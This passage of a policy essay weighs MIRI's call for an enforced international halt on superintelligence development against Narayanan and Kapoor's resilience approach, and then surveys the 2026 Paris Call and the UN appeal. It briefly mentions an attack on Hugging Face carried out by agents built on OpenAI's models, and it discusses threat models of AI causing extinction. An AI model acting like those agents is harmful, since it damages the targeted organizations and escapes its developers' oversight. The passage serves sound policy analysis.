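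Enforcement could be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments should be prepared, as a last resort, to destroy a data center that defies the agreement. Attacking one that belongs to a nuclear power could start the kind of war that most arms control is supposed to prevent. They answer that countries have accepted such risks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that making the threat clear and credible reduces the chance of having to carry it out. How persuasive this is depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to kill everyone.

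A halt would also concentrate power. Whoever runs the inspections would know a great deal about the world's computing, and a government that exempted its own military would have a monopoly on the most powerful AI. MIRI wants the ban to bind governments as well as companies. It could also argue that a race ends with the winner in control of a superintelligence, if anyone is. That makes a halt look better than a race, but critics of a halt may prefer a third option, with many developers and laws that hold each of them responsible.

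A halt would also delay or prevent some of the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a ten-year halt would lead to 300 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so, counting only people alive today, a halt would save lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about four percentage points. MIRI thinks a halt would lower it by far more. On these assumptions, someone who thinks the total risk is 1% should oppose a halt.

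The calculation assumes that the halt works. If only the careful developers stopped, the halt would cause just as many deaths and might reduce the risk very little. But people could keep using existing AI and build specialized systems for medicine during a halt, so it would probably cause fewer than 300 million deaths.

### Resilience instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of the debate, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will still be able to control AI by ordinary means. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI's effects to be just as gradual, since people and institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling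 AI.

They therefore want policy to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They give phishing as an example. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so alignment training can't make a model refuse only the thief. Email filters and security software have access to more of the context, and they also work against criminals who don't use AI.

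On this view, a halt would be harmful as well as unnecessary. Restricting AI to a few approved organizations would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those organizations. One failure or theft could then do much more damage than in a world with many developers and defenders.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Hugging Face's defenders shut the agents out before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, although a smaller organization might not have noticed the agents. But their prediction of slow change looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least in software, where AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

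Resilience suits harms that a society can recover from and, unlike a halt, would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. It doesn't protect against a first failure that society cannot recover from. MIRI expects such a failure, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it too speculative to justify drastic measures that would make other risks worse.

### What governments have agreed to

No government has adopted a halt. The closest thing to an international agreement in late 2026 is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common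 limits on risk, so a signatory could train a model of any size without breaking its promises.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Managing risks implies that development continues, so his appeal is much closer to California's approach than to MIRI's. Even this framework would need the cooperation of the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.
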